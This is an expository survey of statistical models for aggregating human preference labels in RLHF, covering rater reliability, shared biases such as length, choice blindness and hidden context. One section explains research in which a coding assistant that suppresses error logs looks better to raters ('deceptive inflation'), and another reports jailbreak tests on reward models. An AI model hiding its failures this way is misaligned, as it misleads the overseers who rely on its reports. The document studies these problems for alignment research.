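*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents BoRaEM, an algorithm for fitting the Boltzmann-rational model to data with no known right answers. The logistic curve gives no direct formula for the best scores or reliabilities, so BoRaEM adds a hidden variable to each comparison, drawn from a Pólya–Gamma distribution. If the variable's value were known, the log-likelihood would be a simple quadratic. The algorithm replaces the unknown value with its expected value, solves the quadratic problem, and repeats. This is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM).

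1. Set every score to 0 and every reliability to 0.8.
2. For each comparison, compute x = β × (winner's score − loser's score) and the weight κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x), or 1/4 if x = 0. The weight is the hidden variable's expected value.
3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and solve one system of linear equations for all the scores.
4. Hold the scores fixed and update each rater's reliability to Σd / (2Σκd²). Here d is the winner's score minus the loser's, and the sums run over that rater's comparisons.
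5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times. Then shift the scores to average zero, rescale them to a standard size, and adjust the reliabilities to match.
6. Return to step 2 until the likelihood stops improving.

The paper's listing puts step 4 before step 3. With every score at 0, that order would set every reliability to 0 too, and the algorithm would never leave its starting point.

For example, if a rater compares ten pairs of items two points apart and picks the higher-scored item eight times, the sum of d is 8 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 12. When β is 0.8, every weight κ is 0.2075, so Σκd² is 8.3 and the new reliability is 12/(2 × 8.3) = 0.72. The next round gives 0.70, and the value settles at 0.69, where the model predicts exactly 80% correct choices. A rater who split five to five would get 0, and one who picked the higher-scored item twice would end at −0.69.

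The algorithm has no correct answers to compare against, so it measures how well each rater agrees with the weighted consensus of the others. That works when raters' mistakes are independent. If most raters make the same mistake, the ones who avoid it look unreliable.

### The unit and the direction of the scale

The formula contains only the product β(s_i − s_j). Doubling every score and halving every reliability leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, so we can't tell from the data whether careful raters judged similar answers or careless raters judged very different ones. BoRaEM's rescaling in step 5 fixes one of these equivalent solutions by convention. β = 1 still has no absolute meaning, but the ratio between two raters' reliabilities and the ratio between two score gaps are meaningful.

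These ratios are enough to correct the spacing in the pooling example, because the model learns that half the raters are random and ignores them. But the ratios can't show how noisy the best raters are, so the developer still has to choose the overall unit of reward, usually through τ.

For close pairs, Crowd-BT also can't separate a rater's reliability from the gap between scores. The probability that the rater prefers i to j is approximately 0.5 + (2q − 1)(s_i − s_j)/4, which depends only on the product of the reliability term, 2q − 1, and the gap. Crowd-BT does assume that a perfect rater follows Bradley–Terry with its usual noise, but this sets the unit of the scores only through how win rates level off for lopsided pairs. The unit therefore depends on the assumed curve being right.

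The direction of the scale is a more serious ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every score and every reliability also leaves the win rates unchanged. Suppose 60 raters follow the model and 40 do the exact opposite. When the true gap between two scores is 2, plain Bradley–Terry gives an estimate of only 0.31, while a model with reliabilities can use all 100 raters and recover the gap up to the choice of unit. But if 40 raters follow the model and 60 do the opposite, the same method produces an equally clear ranking in reverse order.

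We therefore need an assumption from outside the data, usually that most raters are honest. Starting every rater at q = 1 or β = 0.8 builds this assumption in. Shejole and colleagues write that Crowd-BT needs a gold standard (pairs with known answers) to start from, but Chen and colleagues recommend one only when the average rater is no better than a spammer. Chen and colleagues also suggest making gold pairs from the data, using pairs that more than ten raters have judged with at least 90% agreement. A developer can use these pairs to measure a rater's reliability, but needs a few answers from a trusted expert to check that the majority is honest.

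Shejole and colleagues found that BoRaEM performed equally well whether every reliability started at a positive value or at the corresponding negative one. But the two starting points lead to rankings that are the reverse of each other, so they can perform equally well only if someone reverses the ranking from the negative start. The result therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who uses the method on new data.

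### Tests on real raters and added spammers

The main real-world test used FaceAge, in which 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 face photographs, judging which person looked older. In the smaller Passage dataset, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons of 472 texts by reading difficulty. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly, based on the people's real ages and the texts' standard reading levels.

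| Method | FaceAge | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone, Gaussian noise | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone, Gumbel noise | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, estimating the reliability of 4,091 raters improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. One likely reason for the small gain is that the dataset already excluded workers who failed gold pairs with large age differences, so few spammers were left. Accuracy improved by up to two points on Passage, which has no such screening on record. This fits the explanation, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

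BoRaEM and the Gumbel version of the heterogeneous Thurstone model use the same formula, so their nearly identical accuracy is unsurprising. BoRaEM's practical advantage is speed. It takes 6.6 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 83 seconds for the Gumbel version.

Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers to FaceAge until they made up 44.4% of all workers. The spammers clicked at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or reversed the correct answer, and a final test mixed all three types. BoRaEM and both heterogeneous Thurstone models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry became much worse. The gap, which was 0.2 points on the screened data, widened considerably with the spammers added.

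Plain Bradley–Terry needs many more comparisons when some raters reverse their answers. If these raters cast four ninths of the votes, the better item's lead over 50% shrinks to a ninth of its size, and finding the order of close pairs takes about 81 times as many comparisons. If random clickers cast the same share, five ninths of the lead remains and about three times as many comparisons are enough. More data can therefore recover the order in both cases, but it can't correct the spacing between the items' scores.

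The artificial spammers were also easy to model because a single β can describe each one. Random clicking is β = 0, reversal is a negative β, and always choosing the left side looks like random clicking as long as the sides are shuffled. The reliability of real raters who start carefully and lose interest after an hour changes over time, and the experiment doesn't show how well the models handle such raters.

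### When each rater has made only a few comparisons

Estimating a rater's reliability takes many comparisons. If a rater with β = 1 judges ten pairs of items whose scores differ by one point, the estimate of β has a standard error of about 0.7, which is barely precise enough to distinguish this rater from a spammer. Shejole and colleagues ran simulations with 500 raters and 100 items. When all reliabilities lay between 0 and 1, plain Bradley–Terry ranked the items better than the reliability models while comparisons were scarce, but the reliability models did better once there were enough comparisons to estimate the reliabilities.

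The result changed when reliabilities ranged evenly from −1 to 1. Plain Bradley–Terry then performed poorly however many comparisons it had, because honest and reversed votes cancelled out. Even the reliability models need outside information, or a sample that happens to favor honest raters, to tell the correct ranking from its reverse, because honest raters aren't a majority in such a crowd.

The choice of pairs also affects how much we learn about a rater. For a rater with β near 1, pairs about 2.4 points apart are the most informative, and each gives roughly seven times as much information about the rater as a pair half a point apart. Close pairs are better for learning the scores, so a labelling budget has to cover both kinds. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the next rater and the next pair together, sometimes testing a rater on a pair whose answer is already fairly certain and sometimes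 asking about an uncertain pair. They report reaching 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labelling cost. This target is less demanding than it sounds, because if the best accuracy is 70%, then 90% of it is 63%, and guessing gets 50%.

Another way to cope with sparse data is partial pooling, which combines a rater's own estimate with the average for all raters:

estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average, with w = S² / (S² + V)

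S² is the variance of true reliability between raters, and V is the squared standard error of the rater's own estimate. Suppose reliabilities average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one rater's own estimate is 0.2. If that estimate comes from ten comparisons of pairs one point apart, V is about 0.4 and partial pooling gives 0.69. If it comes from 200 such comparisons, V is about 0.02 and partial pooling gives 0.31. Partial pooling therefore keeps a new rater's estimate close to the average until the rater has made enough comparisons to show a difference.

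BoRaEM also pulls uncertain reliabilities towards a fixed value, but that value is zero. It therefore treats a rater with few comparisons as closer to a spammer than the evidence suggests, which may partly explain why the method is weak on sparse data.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies partial pooling to ratings from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each rater, PEBS fits a line that converts the reward model's output into that person's scores. The line's offset measures how generous the rater is, and its slope measures how strongly their scores respond to the reward. PEBS then pulls each of these numbers towards its average across all raters.

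For 1,394 raters, one shared line predicted new scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced this to 23.7, and partial pooling reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% less than the shared line's error. PEBS also reduced the error by 9.7% on a set of harm ratings. But when Raj tried PEBS with three Llama-family reward models trained to score the coherence of answers, it made predictions worse on two of them.

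The same method should help less with pairwise comparisons. Most of the gain on PRISM came from the offsets, and part of that gain remained after Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs. Offsets cancel when a rater compares two answers, so only the slopes, which play the role of β, would still help. PEBS left the share of correctly ordered pairs unchanged at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope can't change which answer scores higher.

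None of the three comparison models has yet been tested convincingly in RLHF. FaceAge has about 55 comparisons per photograph, while a chatbot answer often appears in only one comparison. A developer can multiply the reward difference in the usual loss by β, but the estimate of each rater's reliability then depends on what the network has learned from other raters' choices about other answers. Shejole and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

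### A noisy preference or none at all

A model that gives each rater a single reliability, β, treats them as equally noisy on every prompt. But someone may have firm views on whether an explanation is clear and none on which of two greetings is friendlier. Suppose a rater follows Bradley–Terry with β = 1 on half the prompts and has no preference on the rest. If the two answers' scores always differ by 2, the rater picks the higher-scored answer 69.0% of the time overall, so the fitted β is 0.40. The model then gives too little weight to their real judgements and too much to their guesses.

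In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They draw on Philip Converse's survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question on different occasions. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

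They propose four consistency tests:

- Temporal: does the rater give the same answer to the same item later?
- Framing: does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Order: does it survive a change in the order of presentation?
- Cross-item: does the rater take a consistent position on different items that involve the same value?

The tests need to be combined. A rater who always clicks the left answer will always pass the temporal test if the answers stay on the same sides, but always fail it if they are swapped. Even then, a rater who reads "helpful" as "brief" can still pass all four tests.

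Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing 0–100 ratings. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, judging mainly by whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so they don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

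The framing test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Three pairs are a narrow basis for a general rate, but that rater's 100-point gap is hard to explain as ordinary noise around a stable view.

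The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave higher harm scores, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. A symmetric noise model can't represent the difference in scores, because in such a model careless raters scatter around the same average as careful ones.

But the scale may explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%. When a label flips, the new one isn't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether such filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers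 can't use those traits to screen raters in advance.

Defenders of latent-score models can reply that these models are designed for variable answers. On this view, someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, equivalent to a Bradley–Terry score difference of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for constructed preferences and agree that training on them can be defensible. But they object that the model treats people the same way when they have no preference or when their answers depend on something irrelevant, such as wording or position.

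If no rater prefers either answer in a pairwise comparison and the sides are shuffled, the votes split evenly and the model correctly estimates a gap of zero between the answers. If only some raters have no preference, their votes shrink the estimated gap, just as random clicking does. Votes that follow an irrelevant feature are worse, because they can make the model estimate a gap where none exists.

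Repeating a comparison with the sides swapped can distinguish a weak preference from no preference. A person who chooses A 75% of the time repeats their choice 62.5% of the time, while a person with no preference repeats it 50% of the time. This difference reaches two standard errors after about 64 repeats, so a developer would have to pool repeats over many pairs of the same kind.

### People who don't notice that their choice has changed

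In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested raters with a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On some trials, the next page showed the chosen answer and asked the participant to explain the choice. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, labelled as the one they had picked.

Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

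It would be easy to conclude that 91% of the choices had no preference behind them, but the written explanations suggest otherwise.

| What the explanation referred to | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The answer the person had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |
| The participant noticed the swap | 9.0% |

In about a third of the trials, people described the merits of their original choice while looking at the answer that had replaced it. They apparently still had their original reasons in mind and had not read the new answer. People showed clear signs of adopting the swapped answer in only about a fifth of the trials. These proportions are somewhat uncertain because language models first coded the explanations, and people then checked the coding.

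The study measures whether people notice a substitution, but not whether they would choose the same answer if they saw the pair again, so it doesn't measure how reliable their labels are. Its task also differs from ordinary rating tasks, which rarely ask for an explanation and many of which keep both answers on the screen. The 200 trials are not independent either, since 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps, compared with the 34 expected if detections were spread evenly. Wu's separate experiments with corrupted training labels test how wrong labels affect a reward model, but the human study doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

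### How often raters agree

Wu's participants compared answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, and agreed with its existing labels only 56.1% of the time. When Anthropic released the dataset in 2022, its researchers agreed with the hired raters about 63% of the time. The reward model that Raj trained on PRISM matched a similar share, 64.0%, of the choices made by people whose data it hadn't seen.

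If the researchers and the hired raters were equally reliable and made independent errors, 63% agreement between them would mean that each group picks the better answer about 75.5% of the time, by the same calculation as for one person's repeated judgements. If some pairs are harder than others, average accuracy must be lower. At least 24% of the labels would then be wrong, compared with Wu's estimate of 10–15%. Both estimates are at or above the noise level at which Sun and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers began to outperform Bradley–Terry reward models.

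Raters who disagree may not be making mistakes. We would also see 63% agreement if 75.5% of people always preferred one answer and 24.5% always preferred the other. Showing the same people some of the pairs again would tell us whether the disagreement comes from mistakes or from stable differences in preference.

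## Biased raters and raters who want different things

More labels bring the ranking closer to the truth when raters' errors are random, but they don't remove a bias that raters share. With a shared bias, the model's uncertainty shrinks around the wrong score as labels are added.

Suppose answer A is half a point better than answer B on the Bradley–Terry scale, but B is longer and every rater overrates the longer answer by one point. Raters then pick B 62.2% of the time. The table shows how the model's posterior changes as labels arrive, assuming a flat prior and votes that split at exactly this rate.

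| Labels | Estimated lead of B | Standard error | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.07 | less than one in a trillion |

Bias does much less harm when it varies at random from one rater to the next than when raters share it. Sun and colleagues even derive Bradley–Terry by assuming random variation of this kind. In their derivation, each rater always gives the same verdict on a pair, based on their own biased evaluation of the two answers, and the randomness comes from which rater judges.

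### Adding a term for the bias

The obvious remedy is to put the bias into the formula. Write ℓ for an answer's length in hundreds of words and γ for the points that raters add per hundred words:

log-odds that i beats j = (s_i − s_j) + γ (ℓ_i − ℓ_j)

With γ = 0.3, an answer 200 words longer than an equally good one has a 0.6-point advantage and wins 64.6% of the time. If we knew γ, we could subtract this advantage and recover the difference in quality.

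Now suppose that longer answers in the dataset really are better, by 0.5 points for every extra hundred words. The log-odds are then 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 times the length difference in hundreds of words. We would expect the same votes from raters with no length bias if a hundred extra words were worth 0.8 points, or from raters with a bias of 0.8 if extra words were worth nothing, so the votes determine only the sum of the bias and the real value of length.

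If quality and length are imperfectly correlated, and the model computes quality from measured features other than length, more data can separate the two. This takes about 5 times as many comparisons at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero, and about 50 times as many at 0.99. But if every answer has its own free score, the two can't be separated even at a correlation of zero, because adding 0.3 points per hundred words to every score and setting γ to zero leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. A neural reward model has much the same problem, because it can compute an answer's length from the text.

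Mistaking length for quality is fairly harmless as long as longer answers are usually better. Training can change that, because a chatbot can learn to add words without adding content. If the reward model adds 0.8 points per hundred words, 500 words of filler raise an answer's score by 4 points.

### Each rater's bias, up to a shared constant

Raters differ in how biased they are, so it is tempting to hope that comparing them will reveal the truth. Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons*, give each rater k a personal bias θ_k towards items from some group. With g = 1 for items in the group and g = 0 for the rest, their model, BARP, is

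P(rater k prefers i to j) = logistic(s_i + θ_k g_i − s_j − θ_k g_j)

A rater's bias toward a group cancels when both items belong to the group or neither does, so those comparisons reveal quality gaps within each group. Comparisons across groups show how raters differ. In the reported experiments, BARP reconstructs individual biases extremely well on synthetic and real data.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that the votes determine each rater's bias relative to the others, but not the average bias. Suppose one rater favours answers with Markdown formatting by 1.5 points and another by 0.5, and formatting is worth nothing in itself. They would vote the same way if formatting were worth one point and their biases were 0.5 and −0.5, which also differ by one point.

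The theorem requires a chain of shared comparisons linking the raters. Given such a chain, knowing one rater's bias would determine everyone else's. Without such outside knowledge, the developer has to choose the shared level by convention.

The same paper shows how much that choice matters. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Sixty simulated raters, with an average bias of about one point towards women's names, voted on answers that ended in a signature. The starting model signed with women's and men's names about equally often. After ordinary DPO, a small model put 96% of its probability on women's names. When DPO included a single bias parameter shared by all raters, the figure was 55% for the small model and 49% for a larger one.

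This seems to contradict the theorem, but the result depended on a convention the researchers had built in. They started training with the bias parameters at zero and a balanced model. In practice the bias parameter absorbed the shared preference, so the chatbot stayed near its original balance. That was the right answer because the starting model was balanced, but one that already favoured one group would have kept that preference. The researchers also describe a version that targets a stated rate, which someone has to choose.

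### How large are the biases?

Ferrara and colleagues studied real raters using MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 people. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown beat answers without it at almost the same rate, with log-odds of 0.98. These figures mix bias with quality, so they overstate the bias if the longer or Markdown-formatted answers were better, and understate it if those answers were worse.

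The two preferences had very different effects on training. Ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens, from 289 (a token is a word or part of one). The share of answers with Markdown rose by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs. So the size of a bias in the labels poorly predicts how much a chatbot's behaviour will change. Modelling the length bias removed about half the extra length. A rival method that penalises length directly removed 77% to 89% of it, but its implicit reward predicted raters' choices less well on pairs that differed in length, which the researchers interpret as a bias towards short answers.

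*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that reward models often give more weight to length or agreement with the user than to factual correctness. Part of this bias may come from the reward model rather than the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) separates the two sources by measuring how strongly a surface feature correlates with human labels and with a reward model's choices on the same pairs. It suggests that reward models often exaggerate tendencies that are modest in the training labels.

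### What separates bias from quality

Position bias is the easiest to separate, because a developer can shuffle where the answers appear on the screen and record their positions. Length and tone are part of the answer itself, so nobody can swap them between two answers without rewriting the text.

A developer can instead rewrite an answer to produce two versions that have the same content but differ in length by 200 words. If the versions are equally good, the votes depend only on γ. With γ = 0.3, about 400 independent votes would measure it with a standard error of 0.05. But padding can make an answer worse, and then the votes measure the bias minus the loss of quality.

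Questions with checkable answers avoid some of that difficulty. Suppose raters compare correct and incorrect solutions, and the correct one wins 90% of the time when it is longer and 75% of the time when it is shorter. The log-odds are 2.20 and 1.10. If the quality gap and the size of the length difference are the same in both sets of comparisons, the quality gap is the average of the two log-odds, 1.65, and the length bias is half their difference, 0.55. However, a bias measured on mathematics may not carry over to advice about a divorce.

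Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared level from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased. For length bias, it isn't obvious who those people would be.

### Bias that replaces judgement

In the formulas so far, the rater weighs quality and bias together, so a large enough quality gap overrides any bias. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, assume that the rater sometimes doesn't weigh quality at all. Their model, FactorBT, can be written as

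P(rater k prefers i to j) = a_k × logistic(s_i − s_j) + (1 − a_k) × logistic(b_k)

The rater judges on merit with probability a_k and otherwise reacts only to irrelevant features of the task, such as an item's position or a page's background design. b_k measures the influence of those features on this rater for this pair.

The next table shows how often the better answer wins when it is on the right. In the first model, raters add one point to the answer on the left. In the second, they ignore quality 30% of the time and just click left.

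| Quality gap | Bias added to the score | Bias replaces judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 68.7% |

FactorBT can extract more information from such a rater's votes than Crowd-BT, which treats left and right votes the same. In this example inattention always produces a left click, so a right vote must come from an actual judgement. Suppose we know that the two answers are two points apart, but not which is better. A right vote then multiplies the odds that the right-hand answer is better by 7.4, as much as a vote from a fully attentive rater would, while a left vote multiplies the odds for the left-hand answer by only 2.4.

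Bugakova and colleagues tested this on the Passage judgements of reading difficulty. They added simulated workers who always chose the first passage, until there were as many simulated workers as real ones. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. FactorBT was also the most accurate before they added any simulated workers, which suggests that the real workers had some position bias too.

In a second test, workers on a platform owned by the search company Yandex compared Google's first page of search results with Yandex's fifth. Some could guess the search engine from the design and tended to favour Yandex. FactorBT still identified Google's page as better after the researchers added left-clickers. But on another set, with both left-clickers and simulated Yandex loyalists, Crowd-BT looked more stable than FactorBT, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

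FactorBT needs a list of features that are certain to be irrelevant. Position and background colour qualify, but length doesn't.

### When working conditions shift the labels

Working conditions can also bias raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or exposure to distressing material could change what raters prefer. They suggest that strained raters may favour answers that immediately acknowledge emotions, offer unconditional validation and delay practical advice.

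If a share f of the judgements comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by δ, that answer's overall win rate rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. RLHF divides this small gap by the penalty coefficient τ, so at τ = 0.1 the ideal system's odds of giving the validating answer become 3.3 times as high.

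Averaging more judgements doesn't remove this shift, even if the judgements are independent. Correlation between raters makes the shift harder to estimate but doesn't change its expected size.

So far this is only a hypothesis. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. A company with records of who judged what, and when, could test the hypothesis with a small sample, since a 15-point shift would reach two standard errors with fewer than 100 independent judgements in each condition. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with cumulative exposure. Stable preferences, after controlling for topic, model version and changes in instructions, would count against it. Outsiders can examine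 only the finished chatbots, and their warmth might equally come from a deliberate product decision.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Unbiased, careful raters can still reward the wrong behaviour if they lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see observations, such as a camera image, instead of everything the system did. The rater forms a belief about what happened and judges the system by the expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

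Suppose a coding assistant can report errors or suppress them. A successful task is worth 1 and a failed one 0. The rater sees only the log. They score a clean log 0.9, because clean logs usually mean success, and a log with errors 0.

| | Reports errors | Suppresses errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeed | 70% | 50% |
| Clean logs | 70% | 100% |
| True average value | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average value to the rater | 0.63 | 0.90 |
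| Average overestimate | 0 | 0.45 |
| Average underestimate | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The rater prefers the assistant that fails more often. Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the system that looks best to raters is not truly the best, raters must overestimate it more than they do the best system, underestimate it less, or both.

The paper calls a rise in overestimation "deceptive inflation" when the system also appears to perform better. The term doesn't imply that the system intends to deceive anyone. Reducing underestimation can waste effort, as when a child vacuums only the rooms where the parents are sitting. The paper calls this "overjustification" when it makes the system less useful.

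If two runs look identical to the rater, collecting more comparisons won't distinguish them. Lang and colleagues discuss modelling the rater's beliefs as a theoretical remedy, but the developer would need to know those beliefs. Showing raters the test results as well as the log may be simpler.

### Raters who misjudge the system

Raters can see everything that happened and still be wrong about what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater assumes perfect driving and prefers that road, the car may learn to take it and then drive off the edge.

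In one model, the rater judges each action by its consequences if the system then behaves as the rater imagines. To test how much a mistaken belief lowers returns, a simulated agent was trained to cross a grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated raters had a belief about how often it did so. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

| Raters' belief about random moves | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 50% |
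|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −10.91 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −7.36 |

Raters with correct beliefs about the agent gave the best results when the agent was perfect or very erratic. But when 10% of its moves were random, raters who assumed it was perfect gave better results than raters who knew the truth. Accurate beliefs about the system are therefore a reasonable aim, but they don't guarantee the best training.

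The researchers also tested whether such beliefs affect real people. Participants watched a simulated car drive well, watched it crash, or saw no video. They then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. The crash group preferred caution more than the good-driving group did (p = 0.015), but neither differed significantly from the no-video group. The effect was small, and the analysis kept only answers given with extremely high confidence. Still, a short video shown before the comparisons was enough to change some of the labels, even though all the clips being compared showed legal driving.

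### Answers that raters can't check

Hard questions combine low reliability with bias. Suppose a rater's log-odds are β times the quality gap plus one point for the more confident answer. A correct but hesitant answer is two points better than a confident wrong one. On an easy question with β = 1, the correct answer leads by one point and wins 73.1% of the time. On a question the rater can hardly check, β might be 0.2. The correct answer then wins only 35.4% of the time, so most raters of this kind choose the wrong answer, and adding more of them will confirm the error.

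A single reliability value for each rater would miss this. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgement. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. The adjustment depends on a good estimate of what raters know, but agreement between raters can't provide one when they make the same mistake.

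### When the majority and the average disagree

So far we have assumed that there is a correct score to recover. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 from answer X and nothing from answer Y, while 30% gain 10 from Y and nothing from X. If everyone votes honestly and without error, X wins 70% of the votes and Bradley–Terry puts it 0.85 points ahead, even though the average benefit is 0.7 for X and 3.0 for Y.

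We can't detect the mistake from the votes, because people would vote the same way if the minority gained only 2 from Y. Y's average benefit would then be 0.6, and X would be the better choice on average too.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the model's data. Here the hidden context is the rater's group. It could also be the instructions the rater followed, a fact only the rater knew, or the rater's mood. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little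 time but may cause a few to miss out on substantial aid.

If people's choices are noisy, their votes can reveal some information about how strongly they prefer an option. If each person follows Bradley–Terry, the 70% who gain 1 from X pick it 73.1% of the time, while those who gain 10 from Y almost always pick Y. X's share of the vote falls from 70% to 51.2%, though it still wins. In principle, we could measure each person's intensity from how often they contradict themselves, but a gap of 5 points produces a contrary vote about once in 150 judgements and a gap of 10 about once in 22,000, so nobody will have enough repeated judgements to tell the two gaps apart.

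### Reward models count votes the Borda way

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, the fitted model ranks them by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs, a score for each answer that can be fitted independently, and a mild penalty that keeps the scores finite. The result fits the earlier point that win totals determine Bradley–Terry scores.

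An answer's Borda count depends on the other answers it is compared with. For example, the majority might rank X first, Y second and some filler answers last, while the minority ranks Y first, the fillers next and X last.

| Answers in the comparisons | Average win rate of X | Average win rate of Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 70% | 30% | X |
| X, Y and one filler | 70% | 65% | X |
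| X, Y and two fillers | 70% | 76.7% | Y |

Adding a second filler reverses the order of X and Y, even though no rater has changed their opinion of either and none ranks a filler first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's result also depends on which answers the developer samples, even with unlimited data.

The Borda order matches the order of average benefit when the variation that hidden context adds to each answer's value is independent between answers and has the same well-behaved distribution for all of them. Ordinary perceptual noise may come close to meeting this condition. The grant example doesn't, because the value of grant information varies far more between students than the value of most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from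 anonymous comparisons alone.

Borda count may sometimes be a better target than the average because it gives less weight to extreme values. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Giving each answer a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a distribution of possible scores. In one version, every answer has a mean and a standard deviation σ, and the win rates follow Thurstone's Case III. This σ represents how much the answer's score varies between people or objectives, so unlike TrueSkill's σ, it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate. A second version learns a probability for each of a fixed set of scores.

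The researchers tested DPL on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Combining the two sets without labelling the objective makes it a hidden context. To measure its effect, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. In the first version of DPL, this was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the combination. The lower share for the combined data shows that DPL detected missing context without labels identifying it.

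The next test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. "Cautious" means they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
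| DPL with mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL with fixed values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

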